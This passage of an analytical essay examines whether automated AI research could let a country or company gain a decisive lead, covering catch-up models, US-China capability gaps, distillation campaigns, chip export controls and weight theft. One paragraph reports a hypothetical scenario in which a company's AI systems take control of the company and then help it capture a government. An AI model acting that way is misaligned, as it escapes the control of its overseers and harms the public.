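Real developers hoard some ideas and share or lose others. In Gan's model, the follower does its own research and also copies a fixed share of the remaining gap every month. Let G be the gap, v the leader's speed, a the speed of the follower's own research and d the share of the gap that it copies each month. Then

change in G per month = v − a − d·G

The wider the gap, the more the follower can copy. If the leader advances at speed v, the follower's own research advances at a slower speed a, and copying closes a fraction d of the gap per unit of time, then the gap moves towards (v − a)/d and stays there.

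Suppose the leader gains 10 points of capability a month, while the follower gains 4 from its own research and copies 10% of the gap. The gap settles at 60 points, where the follower copies 6 points a month and so matches the leader's pace. The leader takes six months to gain 60 points, so the follower is six months behind. If both research efforts become ten times faster but the follower still copies 10% of the gap a month, the gap widens to 600 points and the follower remains six months behind. If copying also becomes ten times faster, the gap stays at 60 points and the lead shrinks to about 18 days.

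So much depends on whether ideas spread faster when research speeds up. Kokotajlo had argued that leaks and spying would speed up less than research, and he still thought so after his retraction. He was unsure whether this would offset the automatic shrinking of the lead, but he guessed that a decisive advantage was more likely this time than in earlier periods of accelerating technology. Anyone who expects a country to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier capabilities, as Anthropic thinks the United States might, needs some version of this argument.

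Secrecy about results helps the leader too, even if rivals could not have copied the methods. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms whose internal systems become visible to rivals only after a delay. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a firm can build before anyone responds. If capability doubles every year, a three-month delay hides a quarter of a doubling. If progress is ten times faster, the same delay hides 2.5 doublings, so a rival watching public releases could badly underestimate how far behind it is.

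Copying also makes it harder to say how long a lead is. In Gan's main example, the follower is where the leader was six months ago, but it would need twelve months to catch a leader that stopped, because 81% of its initial progress comes from copying, which slows as less remains to be copied. Catching up can also take less time than the lag. If both countries paused for two years while their stocks of chips kept growing, the capability gap would not change, but a follower that then broke the pause could close it in 5.7 months. These figures come from a scenario with assumed inputs, and nobody has measured how much of a real follower's progress comes from the leader.

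### A country might pull ahead, but could a company?

Christiano accepted more of the original argument than Kokotajlo had expected. He agreed that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. He doubted that a company could do the same.

Christiano's reason was mostly about money. A company that hoards its technology gives up income it could spend on developing more, so it should fall behind competitors that sell theirs. Rich backers can cover the difference for a while, as they did for DeepMind, but if AI were making the economy grow very fast, a backer who earned nothing from AI would soon be poor compared with those who did. A project with more compute than everyone else combined would already account for a large fraction of the world's spending, and he thought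 it should then be described as a coalition of states.

The objection is weaker against a company that sells access to its models but keeps their weights and its research methods secret, as several leading developers do, because it earns money without giving away most of what it knows. Still, a state can tax a whole economy to fund a secret project, so the funding argument favours states.

The leader's starting size also matters. Kokotajlo based his thirty-year figure on great powers, which were already a sizeable fraction of the world. In 2019, a project spending a billion dollars a year was roughly a hundred-thousandth the size of the world economy and would have had to double about seventeen times to match it. Today's largest developers are much bigger and need fewer doublings, but a lead that would be enough for the United States might not be enough for a company.

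Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a corporation taking over the US government from inside rather than going to war with it, through lobbying and activism made more effective by its technology and "maybe some skullduggery". He usually also assumed that the company's AI systems had taken control of the company first. Small groups have sometimes seized big states. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with a few hundred soldiers and brought down the Aztec Empire in about two years, but he had tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the population he was fighting.

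If a company took this route, its lead over other developers would matter less than its lead over the officials it was trying to influence. A company three months ahead of its closest competitor could be years ahead of a government department that had barely begun to use AI. But the competitor would have its own lobbyists, using AI systems almost as good, and a strong incentive to warn the same officials.

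## How large are the leads today?

On public tests, the best Chinese models are roughly four to nine months behind the best American ones, and the two leading American companies are within weeks of each other. A lead of four to nine months would equal the thirty-year lead in Kokotajlo's argument only if progress ran 40 to 90 times as fast as it did in the industrial era.

The estimates differ partly because the gap moved during 2026, but mostly because people measure different things and call all of them "the gap".

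### How Epoch AI counts the months

Many of the estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index. The record score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI found a pace of only 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models lagged the best American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, with a low of four months and a high of 14. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model available and checks how long ago the best American model last scored the same or lower, counting scores within one point of each other as equal. It then averages the daily results. The lag was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier. American developers built every model that held the top score during those years.

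Epoch AI also estimates that between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months and eight points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11 points) behind the best closed models, whose developers don't release the weights. This is largely the same gap as the one between American and Chinese models, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed.

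At 14 points a year, eight points should take about seven months (8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9). Epoch's figure is only four months because it uses a generous test for whether an open model has caught up. Benchmark results are noisy, so Epoch resamples them many times and recalculates every model's score each time. It counts an open model as level with an earlier leader if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations, so a model that loses to the old leader in 94% of them still passes.

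If the open model must have the higher central score, the average lag grows to six months. The straight-line conversion gives about a month more, which is about what one would expect when the frontier moves in jumps. Epoch counts back to the day a better closed model came out, whereas the conversion assumes the frontier had passed that level some weeks earlier. Six or seven months is the better figure for most purposes. Four months is how long open models take to reach scores that can't be clearly distinguished from those of closed models.

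### Kimi K3 and the record in 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, found a somewhat larger gap in the spring. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from April, about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that Chinese model, from June, about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months.

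On 16 July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which had 2.8 trillion parameters and was by far the largest open-weight model yet. Across 35 benchmarks, it beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But Moonshot chose the benchmarks, and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the blogger scaling01, points out that 24 of them involve vision or agent tasks and none cover hacking or biology. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

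Epoch AI later gave Kimi K3 a score of 157.3, against 162.5 for Claude Fable 5, the leader at the time. By Epoch's counting rule, the American frontier had last been at Kimi K3's level 4.4 months earlier, just before OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro in March. The straight-line conversion also gives 4.4 months here, based on a gap of 5.2 points and a rate of 14 points a year.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a wide gap in hacking ability between Kimi K3 and the strongest American models. Two government bodies, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models had done so in six and seven. The two bodies also gave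 it 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to use one to run its own code, whereas the strongest models did so with 20 of the 41 on average. Kimi K3's overall score on that test was 32.2%, compared with 76.2% for the strongest models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

These results cover hacking only, and Kimi K3's overall cyber rating depends on a single benchmark. The testers also switched off the safeguards that restrict the American models in public use. That is the right way to measure raw ability, but it makes the measured gap wider than the one ordinary customers would notice.

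The joint assessment does not give the difference in months. Chris McGuire, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), interprets the difference as a lag of about six months in cyber capabilities, and puts China six to eight months behind in general. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought the model was at least four months behind overall, and his median guess was six.

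New American releases soon lengthened the lag. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, and ninth two months later. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months. The reasons included export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities.

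Epoch's rule gives a similar figure if Kimi K3 was still the best Chinese model on 9 November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174 on Epoch's index. Kimi K3's lag would then have grown from 4.4 months to 8.2. If a stronger Chinese model came out before then, the true figure would be smaller.

### Why some reports say three per cent

News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound tiny. In March 2026, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7%, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as summarised in Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6% for June, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US*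 (2026) put the gap at around 3% by October, again the lowest on record. June's 6% could not be a record low after March's 2.7% if both used the same measure, so the figures can't be combined into a trend.

The percentages also depend on where a scale starts. Stanford's figure compares a rating of 1,503 with one about 40 points lower. If these ratings work as they do in chess, a 40-point lead means the leader wins about 56% of head-to-head comparisons. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave those odds unchanged but cut the gap to 1.6%. Epoch's index has the same problem. Kimi K3 scores 3% below Claude Fable 5, but GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores only 22% below Fable 5, a gap most people would consider too small for three years of AI progress.

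Even when leads are measured in months, the results depend heavily on the choice of tests. According to scaling01's calculations, Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index when it came out. That index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, which are among Kimi K3's strengths. Epoch's index instead uses the results to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch's index is the better guide to general capability, but the Artificial Analysis index may be closer to what a business would notice in daily use.

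Reasonable tests can give very different estimates of how far a single model, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, lags behind the frontier. CAISI estimated its overall lag at eight months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that V4 Pro matched a model five months older on short hacking tasks, but on a simulated corporate network it did worse than a model seven months older that had not been at the frontier even when it was new.

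All these figures are backward-looking, and catching up can take longer than the lag, as it did in Gan's model. When scaling01 extended the Chinese trend on Epoch's index, it reached the level of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced that model in April 2026. The forecast used a preliminary score for Kimi K3 that was almost two points too low, so the 11-month estimate is probably about a month too long.

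### Gaps between American companies

The record on Epoch's index has passed between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic since late 2024, sometimes after only weeks. Google took it with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and OpenAI took it back 23 days later. Anthropic took the record in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, which scored less than a point above OpenAI's best model.

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above OpenAI's previous best. That lead was equivalent to about four months of progress at the usual pace, but eight days after Fable 5.2's release, Epoch reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

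The two companies have also reached the same mathematical results at almost the same time. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. Anthropic then posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the central idea on 16 October. On 23 November, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, both companies released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Matching results are weaker evidence of equal ability when one company publishes first, because knowing that a problem can be solved makes it easier to solve. If Anthropic's dates are right, its model found the central idea for the first result without that help.

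The gap can be larger on individual tests. Claude Fable 5 solved 88% of the hardest FrontierMath problems, compared with about 75% for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

The other American companies were much further behind in the summer. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September, the best scores were 157.1 for Google, 156.2 for xAI and 155.2 for Meta, all slightly below Kimi K3's 157.3. These differences are well within the margin of error, and Google's best score came from its line of smaller, faster models. Still, only two American companies held a lead over China at that point, and either one alone would have kept the gap about the same size.

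### Models that nobody outside can test

Public scores cover only the models that outsiders can use, and a company might keep its best one for its own research. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, though scaling01 cautions that the internal version may have differed. scaling01 estimates that it would score about 161 on Epoch's index. The best public model in late February scored 156.2, so Anthropic's researchers may have been working with a system about four months ahead of anything outsiders could measure. (OpenAI released a model of that standard on 23 April, and presumably its own staff had it earlier, so Anthropic's lead over its closest rival was probably shorter.)

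Independent testers may be unable to measure a model fully even after a company announces it. They could not score Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it to the public. They could test Claude Fable 5, but its safeguards sent questions to an older model on roughly 8% of the tasks in the Artificial Analysis index, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*.

Both practices probably make the American lead look smaller than it is. Chinese companies may hold back models too, but a developer that usually publishes its weights soon after training has less unreleased progress. Adding a month or two to the estimated lead would be reasonable, though nobody outside the companies could check that adjustment.

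Developers can also train their models to score well on public benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see, perhaps because open-weight developers work harder to raise public scores. Mowshowitz suspects that Kimi K3 is less impressive in practice than on benchmarks. He adds that Moonshot tested the model at maximum effort, where it usually used far more text than its American rivals did in similar tests.

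Models with similar benchmark scores can perform differently on real work. In Epoch's November test on its own staff's tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, though the two were roughly tied on the index. A company with different work might well find the order reversed.

### Compute

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States has five times as much compute as China, or about 83% of the two countries' combined total. The Stanford report counts 5,427 AI data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. This count is a crude measure of compute, since one new site may contain more chips than a hundred old ones.

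National totals can also mislead because companies rent or place chips abroad. McGuire reports that the White House said Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand.

The leading companies disclose little about their stocks of chips, so outsiders mostly estimate compute one model at a time. Epoch AI estimates total training calculations at 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, 6.6 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 9.7 × 10^24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and labels the first two figures speculative. If these estimates are roughly right, xAI used more than seven times as much compute as OpenAI and still got a lower score. DeepSeek, nine months after Grok 4, scored two points higher than it with about a fiftieth of the compute. Better methods had more than made up for the difference in compute, at least for matching a model that was no longer at the frontier. Training figures leave out experiments,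 which take up much of a laboratory's compute and would be the main use of a larger stock of chips.

### Have the gaps widened since automation took off?

If AI research automation were producing a runaway lead, each new Chinese record-holder should arrive further behind than the last. The table applies Epoch's counting rule to its scores from September 2026, for six models that were the best in China when they came out. (The first lag is a little below the four-month minimum that Epoch published, which came from an earlier version of the scores.)

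| Chinese model and release date | Points behind the American leader | Lag if the frontier gains 14 points a year | Lag by Epoch's counting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, July 2025 | 2.7 | 2.3 months | 3.3 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 4.2 | 3.6 months | 4.9 months |
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 6.9 | 5.9 months | 5.7 months |
| GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 7.7 | 6.6 months | 4.6 months |
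| Qwen3.7-Max, May 2026 | 8.2 | 7.0 months | 5.2 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 5.2 | 4.4 months | 4.4 months |

The lag in the last column rose during 2025 and then stopped rising. The gap in points tripled between July 2025 and May 2026, which alone would be consistent with the leader pulling away, but the release of Kimi K3 reversed more than half of that increase. The dates in the table are also the most favourable ones for China, because the lag grows between releases.

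Other measures differ on whether the lead is shrinking or growing. AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on hacking in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It warned that this did not show whether they would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Epoch's average lag for open models grew from three months in the period through October 2025 to four months in early 2026. Through July, none of these series looks like a runaway lead.

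However, a lag of the same length now represents more progress. In May 2024, the best Chinese model was 14 months and about four points behind the leader. Kimi K3 was less than five months behind but trailed by five points. Mowshowitz likewise observes that Kimi K3's lag is shorter than earlier ones, but that each month now represents more progress.

November's results are the best evidence so far for a widening gap. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, six points above Epoch's trend line and at the top of the range Epoch had expected for the next record. That put it 17 points ahead of Kimi K3, twice the largest gap in the table, although a newer Chinese model may have narrowed it. Because OpenAI responded quickly, any widening was between the two leading companies and everyone else, not between the two leaders.

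It is also early to expect a clear answer. The research that Anthropic's AI systems do with only high-level supervision rose steeply between March and August 2026. Most models in the table came out before that rise could have affected them much, and a model that benefited from it might not reach the public until months later.

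## How do rivals catch up, and can the leader stop them?

A follower closes the gap by doing its own research and by copying the leader's, so a leader that wants to pull away has to slow one or the other. Gan's model illustrates how much each would matter, although its inputs are invented. In the earlier example, the follower copied 10% of the gap each month and ended up six months behind. If the leader halved the copying rate, the lag would grow to 12 months. If it instead halved the follower's own research, perhaps by denying it chips, the lag would be eight months. Doing both would make it 16 months. The gap would widen slowly. With copying halved, it would move only about a quarter of the way to its new level in the first six months.

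### Ideas and the people who carry them

The knowledge that an approach works is the easiest thing for rivals to copy. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it kept the training method secret but published a graph showing that the model did better the longer it worked on a problem. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks that even this made similar systems much easier to build. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, and published the weights and an account of the training, which saved other developers much of the search for a method that worked.

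Researchers also take what they know with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and by 2026 the two companies were taking turns setting the record on Epoch's index. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri points out that confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law protect specific information but not general expertise. He also cites an estimate that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China. This suggests that the United States and China draw on the same pool of talent, but many of those researchers work in the United States, so the figure doesn't establish which way knowledge flows between the two countries.

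Secrecy can't stop a rival from finding the same idea independently. Companies that read the same papers and buy similar chips tend to try similar things. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic announced refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis at almost the same time. Automating AI research should make independent discovery more common, because a company that can run thousands of attempts at once will miss fewer of the ideas it could find.

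### Open weights and falling costs

Rivals can also build on many open-weight models. Developers openly released about 66% of the new foundation models (large general-purpose models) of 2023, up from 44% in 2022, according to figures Abiri cites. But the leading American companies keep their best weights closed, so the best open models are usually some months behind the frontier. A rival can use them to get close to the leader but needs another way to close the remaining gap.

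Capabilities also spread because they get cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. On one test of PhD-level science, the cost of scoring 75% fell much faster than average, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

These are the costs of running a model, not of developing one. Training costs seem to have fallen more slowly. Abiri cites an estimate that matching GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, cost $4.6 million that year and $450,000 in 2022, which is roughly a threefold drop each year. The leader also benefits from cheaper methods and can spend the savings on its next model. Falling costs therefore make it very likely that others will reach today's frontier, but they don't by themselves shorten the lag.

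### Learning from the leader's answers

In distillation, a developer asks a strong "teacher" model questions and trains its own "student" model on the answers. This saves compute because the developer can reuse a difficult answer many times after getting it once. In November 2024, about two months after OpenAI announced o1, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 of its answers, translating them and using the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B. They needed neither OpenAI's method nor a base model of their own. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes the Reuters review that found this case among more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents.

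The practice has since grown. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Alibaba and others mainly wanted Claude's step-by-step reasoning, because a model can learn more from a worked solution than from the answer alone. In Anthropic's own experiments, distillation brought large gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

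People disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason the gap had narrowed. A September advisory from three US security agencies, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), similarly calls distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was only one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. China's commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies use too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

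Some of the advisory's details are shaky. It dates DeepSeek's distillation for V3 and R1 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of teacher models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released later. It also reports that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which came out only weeks before Moonshot announced K3, so that data could have affected only the last stage of training. Distillation also requires a strong base model, and Moonshot needed a great deal of skill and compute to build one with 2.8 trillion parameters. Distillation probably explains a good part of how Chinese companies stay close to the leaders, but not how they first caught up.

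### Spies and stolen weights

A thief who takes a model's weights can run the model without knowing how to make it. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a model the size of Kimi K3 take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive and would take about six hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second office connection. In March 2023, someone leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA, which Meta had shared only with approved researchers, and other developers soon built many new models from them. A breach at OpenAI the same year exposed details of its AI development.

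*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) concludes that frontier AI research is vulnerable to espionage and sabotage, particularly by China. In an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo recalled security experts at major AI companies saying that China had probably already penetrated those companies. This account is second-hand, and outsiders can't check it. Chinese companies put a lot of effort into distilling weaker models, which would be odd if they had the best American weights. But their government may have stolen the weights without sharing them.

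Spies can also carry ideas to rivals. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can write down, from tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is harder to pass on. It predicts that future AI spies will act out of nationalism, belief in open source or a desire for money. Money may matter more than it did for nuclear spies, because most AI research happens in private companies, where the penalties for spying are lower.

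### Keeping the best models out of reach

Rivals cannot distil a model they cannot query. As of September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Claude Mythos Preview or Claude Mythos 5, neither of which it offers to the general public. But Anthropic gives up sales by holding a model back, and competitors can undo the benefit by releasing a similar one. OpenAI released a model about as capable as Mythos Preview two months after Anthropic's staff began using theirs. Chinese companies could then learn from OpenAI's model, so Anthropic's restraint had denied them that level of ability for only those two months.

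Restricting access by country has worked badly. Anthropic does not allow use from China, but Chinese companies reach its models through resellers that set up thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment details. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's replies as if they came from Kimi, and saved some of them for training. American law was little help at first. *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that in June, export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale.

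Technical defences have done better. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training than the full text, and Anthropic uses automated detectors and identity checks to find and ban distillers. The Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills but gave up because the model's safeguards were spoiling the results. Its employees then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. Strong protection at one company may therefore just send distillers to the least protected of the good models. For this reason, the NSA, CISA and FBI want American companies to share what they know about these campaigns. The agencies also recommend subtly altering answers to suspected distillers.

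The best evidence that blocking can slow a rival is one anonymous source's account of one delayed model. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the source told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. On 23 November Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models with two to three trillion. If that is right, improving its own methods made up for some of what Z.ai had lost.

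There is less evidence on whether tighter security has prevented theft, because companies rarely publish details of attacks and successful thieves try to leave no trace. Limiting how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights should help. At one megabit per second, copying the 2.8-terabyte file would take more than eight months. Such a limit does little to protect ideas, because a person can explain them in an afternoon.

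### Restricting chips

The United States introduced its first controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. According to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026), some experts then thought the country was at least three years ahead in AI. The lead has since shrunk to months. This doesn't prove that the controls failed, because China might have caught up completely without them.

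The American controls also had a large gap, because they banned sales of the most advanced chips to China but let Chinese companies rent the same chips in other countries. A rule announced on 16 November tries to stop this. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the rule requires overseas data centres serving companies in China and certain other countries to identify their end users. The rule also adds licensing requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on.

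According to The Business Times, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind the frontier when it came out. If each new Moonshot model started that far behind, the company's best model would be 7.4 months behind on average with a release every six months and 10.4 months behind with a release every year, because the lag grows until the next release. Other Chinese companies' releases could shorten the national lag, but the rule affects many of them too. A Z.ai source thought the rule could delay GLM-5.5 until 2027.

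Demand already seems to be falling. Data centres in Asia are looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, and the price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7% between the end of October and late November. The price may have fallen for other reasons, but if Chinese companies are leaving the market, their American rivals can now rent more compute for the same money.

Abiri thinks that such controls can backfire. Chinese companies responded to earlier controls by stockpiling chips, renting others and learning to do more with less. Abiri's main example is DeepSeek, whose R1 model matched o1 for about $6 million in training costs, compared with roughly $100 million for its American competitors. This comparison is too favorable to DeepSeek, because the $6 million figure comes from its technical report on V3, the model underlying R1, and the NSA, CISA and FBI object that it leaves out the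 true cost of distilled data. Abiri also cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which those affected by controls spent more on research and filed more patents. This doesn't show, though, that the companies produced the working chips that Chinese AI developers need. Scarcity probably did make those developers more efficient, but DeepSeek published many of its methods, so American companies could adopt them and still have more hardware.

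### Would automated research keep its secrets?

Kokotajlo expects automating AI research to remove much of the risk that the leader's employees will leak its secrets. If AI systems do the research inside a data centre, hardly any humans need to know the important ones, so foreign agents would have few people to recruit. Kokotajlo also thinks that a company could stop its AI systems from leaking more easily than it could stop thousands of employees, and that more advanced AI would make the company harder to hack.

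Rivals also gain less from copying a leader that progresses faster. If the leader progresses 100 times faster than normal and rivals need six months to reverse-engineer a new product, their copy will be fifty years out of date at the normal rate of progress. Kokotajlo uses the same reasoning in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* to explain why no country conquered the world during the Industrial Revolution. Thieves then had a whole economy to steal from and decades to do it, whereas an AI company could keep its ideas inside one organisation and might need to protect them for only a few months.

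Davidson agrees that spying would become less effective but doubts that much technology spreads that way. More of it spreads through publishing and sales. AI systems that can design a better robot still need factories, raw materials and workers to build it, and most of these are outside the United States. American companies would compete to sell their AI's services to, say, a German manufacturer, which would then build the new machines in Germany and learn from them. The US government could forbid such sales, but at a large cost to American companies. Davidson also sees no reason why AI should speed up invention more than copying, since someone copying an invention starts with extra clues.

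Kokotajlo answers that the copier would need AI about as good as the leader's. German engineers working without it would still take months or years. With AI six months behind the frontier, they would be faster, but perhaps still too slow. Davidson concedes that in a fast intelligence explosion, it is plausible that Germany could not keep up by using Chinese AI, because a six-month gap might be like the leader having a thousand times as many researchers who also think four times as fast. But if the explosion levels off while factories are still expanding, Germany will get AI about as good as the leader's and may have years to catch up. Kokotajlo doubts that the leader would leave Germany alone for that long.

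The outcome therefore depends largely on whether the leader sells its best AI. The leading companies sell very good models, and rivals are already using these models to help copy them. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to run and monitor training, and Alibaba used it to research new model designs. As long as this continues, rivals will be able to copy faster than humans could alone. A company that kept its best systems for itself would fit Kokotajlo's picture better, but it would need enough money to do without the sales, or a government willing to pay.

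Automation also makes theft more rewarding. A spy today may steal a description of a method but not the experience needed to make it work. If AI systems did all the research, their weights would contain much of that tacit knowledge, and anyone who stole the weights would have a copy of the AI researchers along with their findings.

### Is a lasting lead only an assumption?

Abiri argues mainly against the idea that countries should drop safety rules to win the AI race. That policy makes sense only if the winner stays ahead for a long time, which Abiri says its supporters assume without showing. As counterevidence, Abiri cites a public ranking based on people's comparisons of models' answers, in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points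 to 0.3 in a year. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure and attracted nearly twelve times as much private investment.

The gap did not keep narrowing in later data. Stanford put it at 2.7% in March 2026, apparently using the same kind of ranking, which was slightly higher than a year earlier. By Epoch's rule, China was still more than four months behind in July 2026 and perhaps eight by November. Part of the earlier convergence was also an effect of the tests. Once two models answer nearly every MMLU question correctly, their scores are almost the same, even if the models differ greatly on harder work. Abiri expected rivals to reach "functional parity" quickly, but they have stayed a few months short of it.

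Abiri makes a stronger case about how long leads last. None of the American leads over China that Epoch measured after 2023 exceeded 14 months, so Abiri is right that anyone who expects a lead of several years is assuming something that has not happened yet. But Abiri's data come from a time when the leading companies did little to prevent distillation and China could freely rent American chips abroad. The data show how fast AI spreads under those conditions, both of which have begun to change.

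### What a follower cannot copy quickly

Ideas and model weights can cross a border in hours, unlike chips, power stations and factories. Suppose AI systems did all the research, and a follower with a fifth of the leader's chips stole its best model. The follower would draw level that day, but it could run only a fifth as many AI researchers and experiments, so by Tadepalli's formula it would progress at a fifth of the speed. After six months it would have made only as much progress as the leader made in 1.2 months. It would then need two more years to reach the leader's new position, so it would have to keep stealing models to stay close.

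A follower that has plenty of chips but lacks the latest ideas is in a much better position. It can test many guesses, rediscover some of what the leader is hiding, and make full use of anything that leaks. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, so its main shortage is chips.

China cannot fix that shortage just by stealing designs. The most advanced chips require lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Davidson points out that firms like ASML keep sensitive data on machines with no internet connection, and that much of what they know is in their employees' heads. The United States also depends on foreign suppliers, including ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. It can keep China short of chips only while its allies cooperate, and some senators want a law to compel countries such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions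 on exports to Chinese chipmakers.

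## Have capability leads turned into market dominance?

OpenAI had the best model and most of the sales when the chatbot market took off in late 2022. It has since shared the lead in capability, and in early 2026 Anthropic overtook it in sales. Anthropic's best public model then scored slightly below OpenAI's on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the link between having the best model and winning the market is weaker than the dominance argument requires.

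### Sales and scores since 2022

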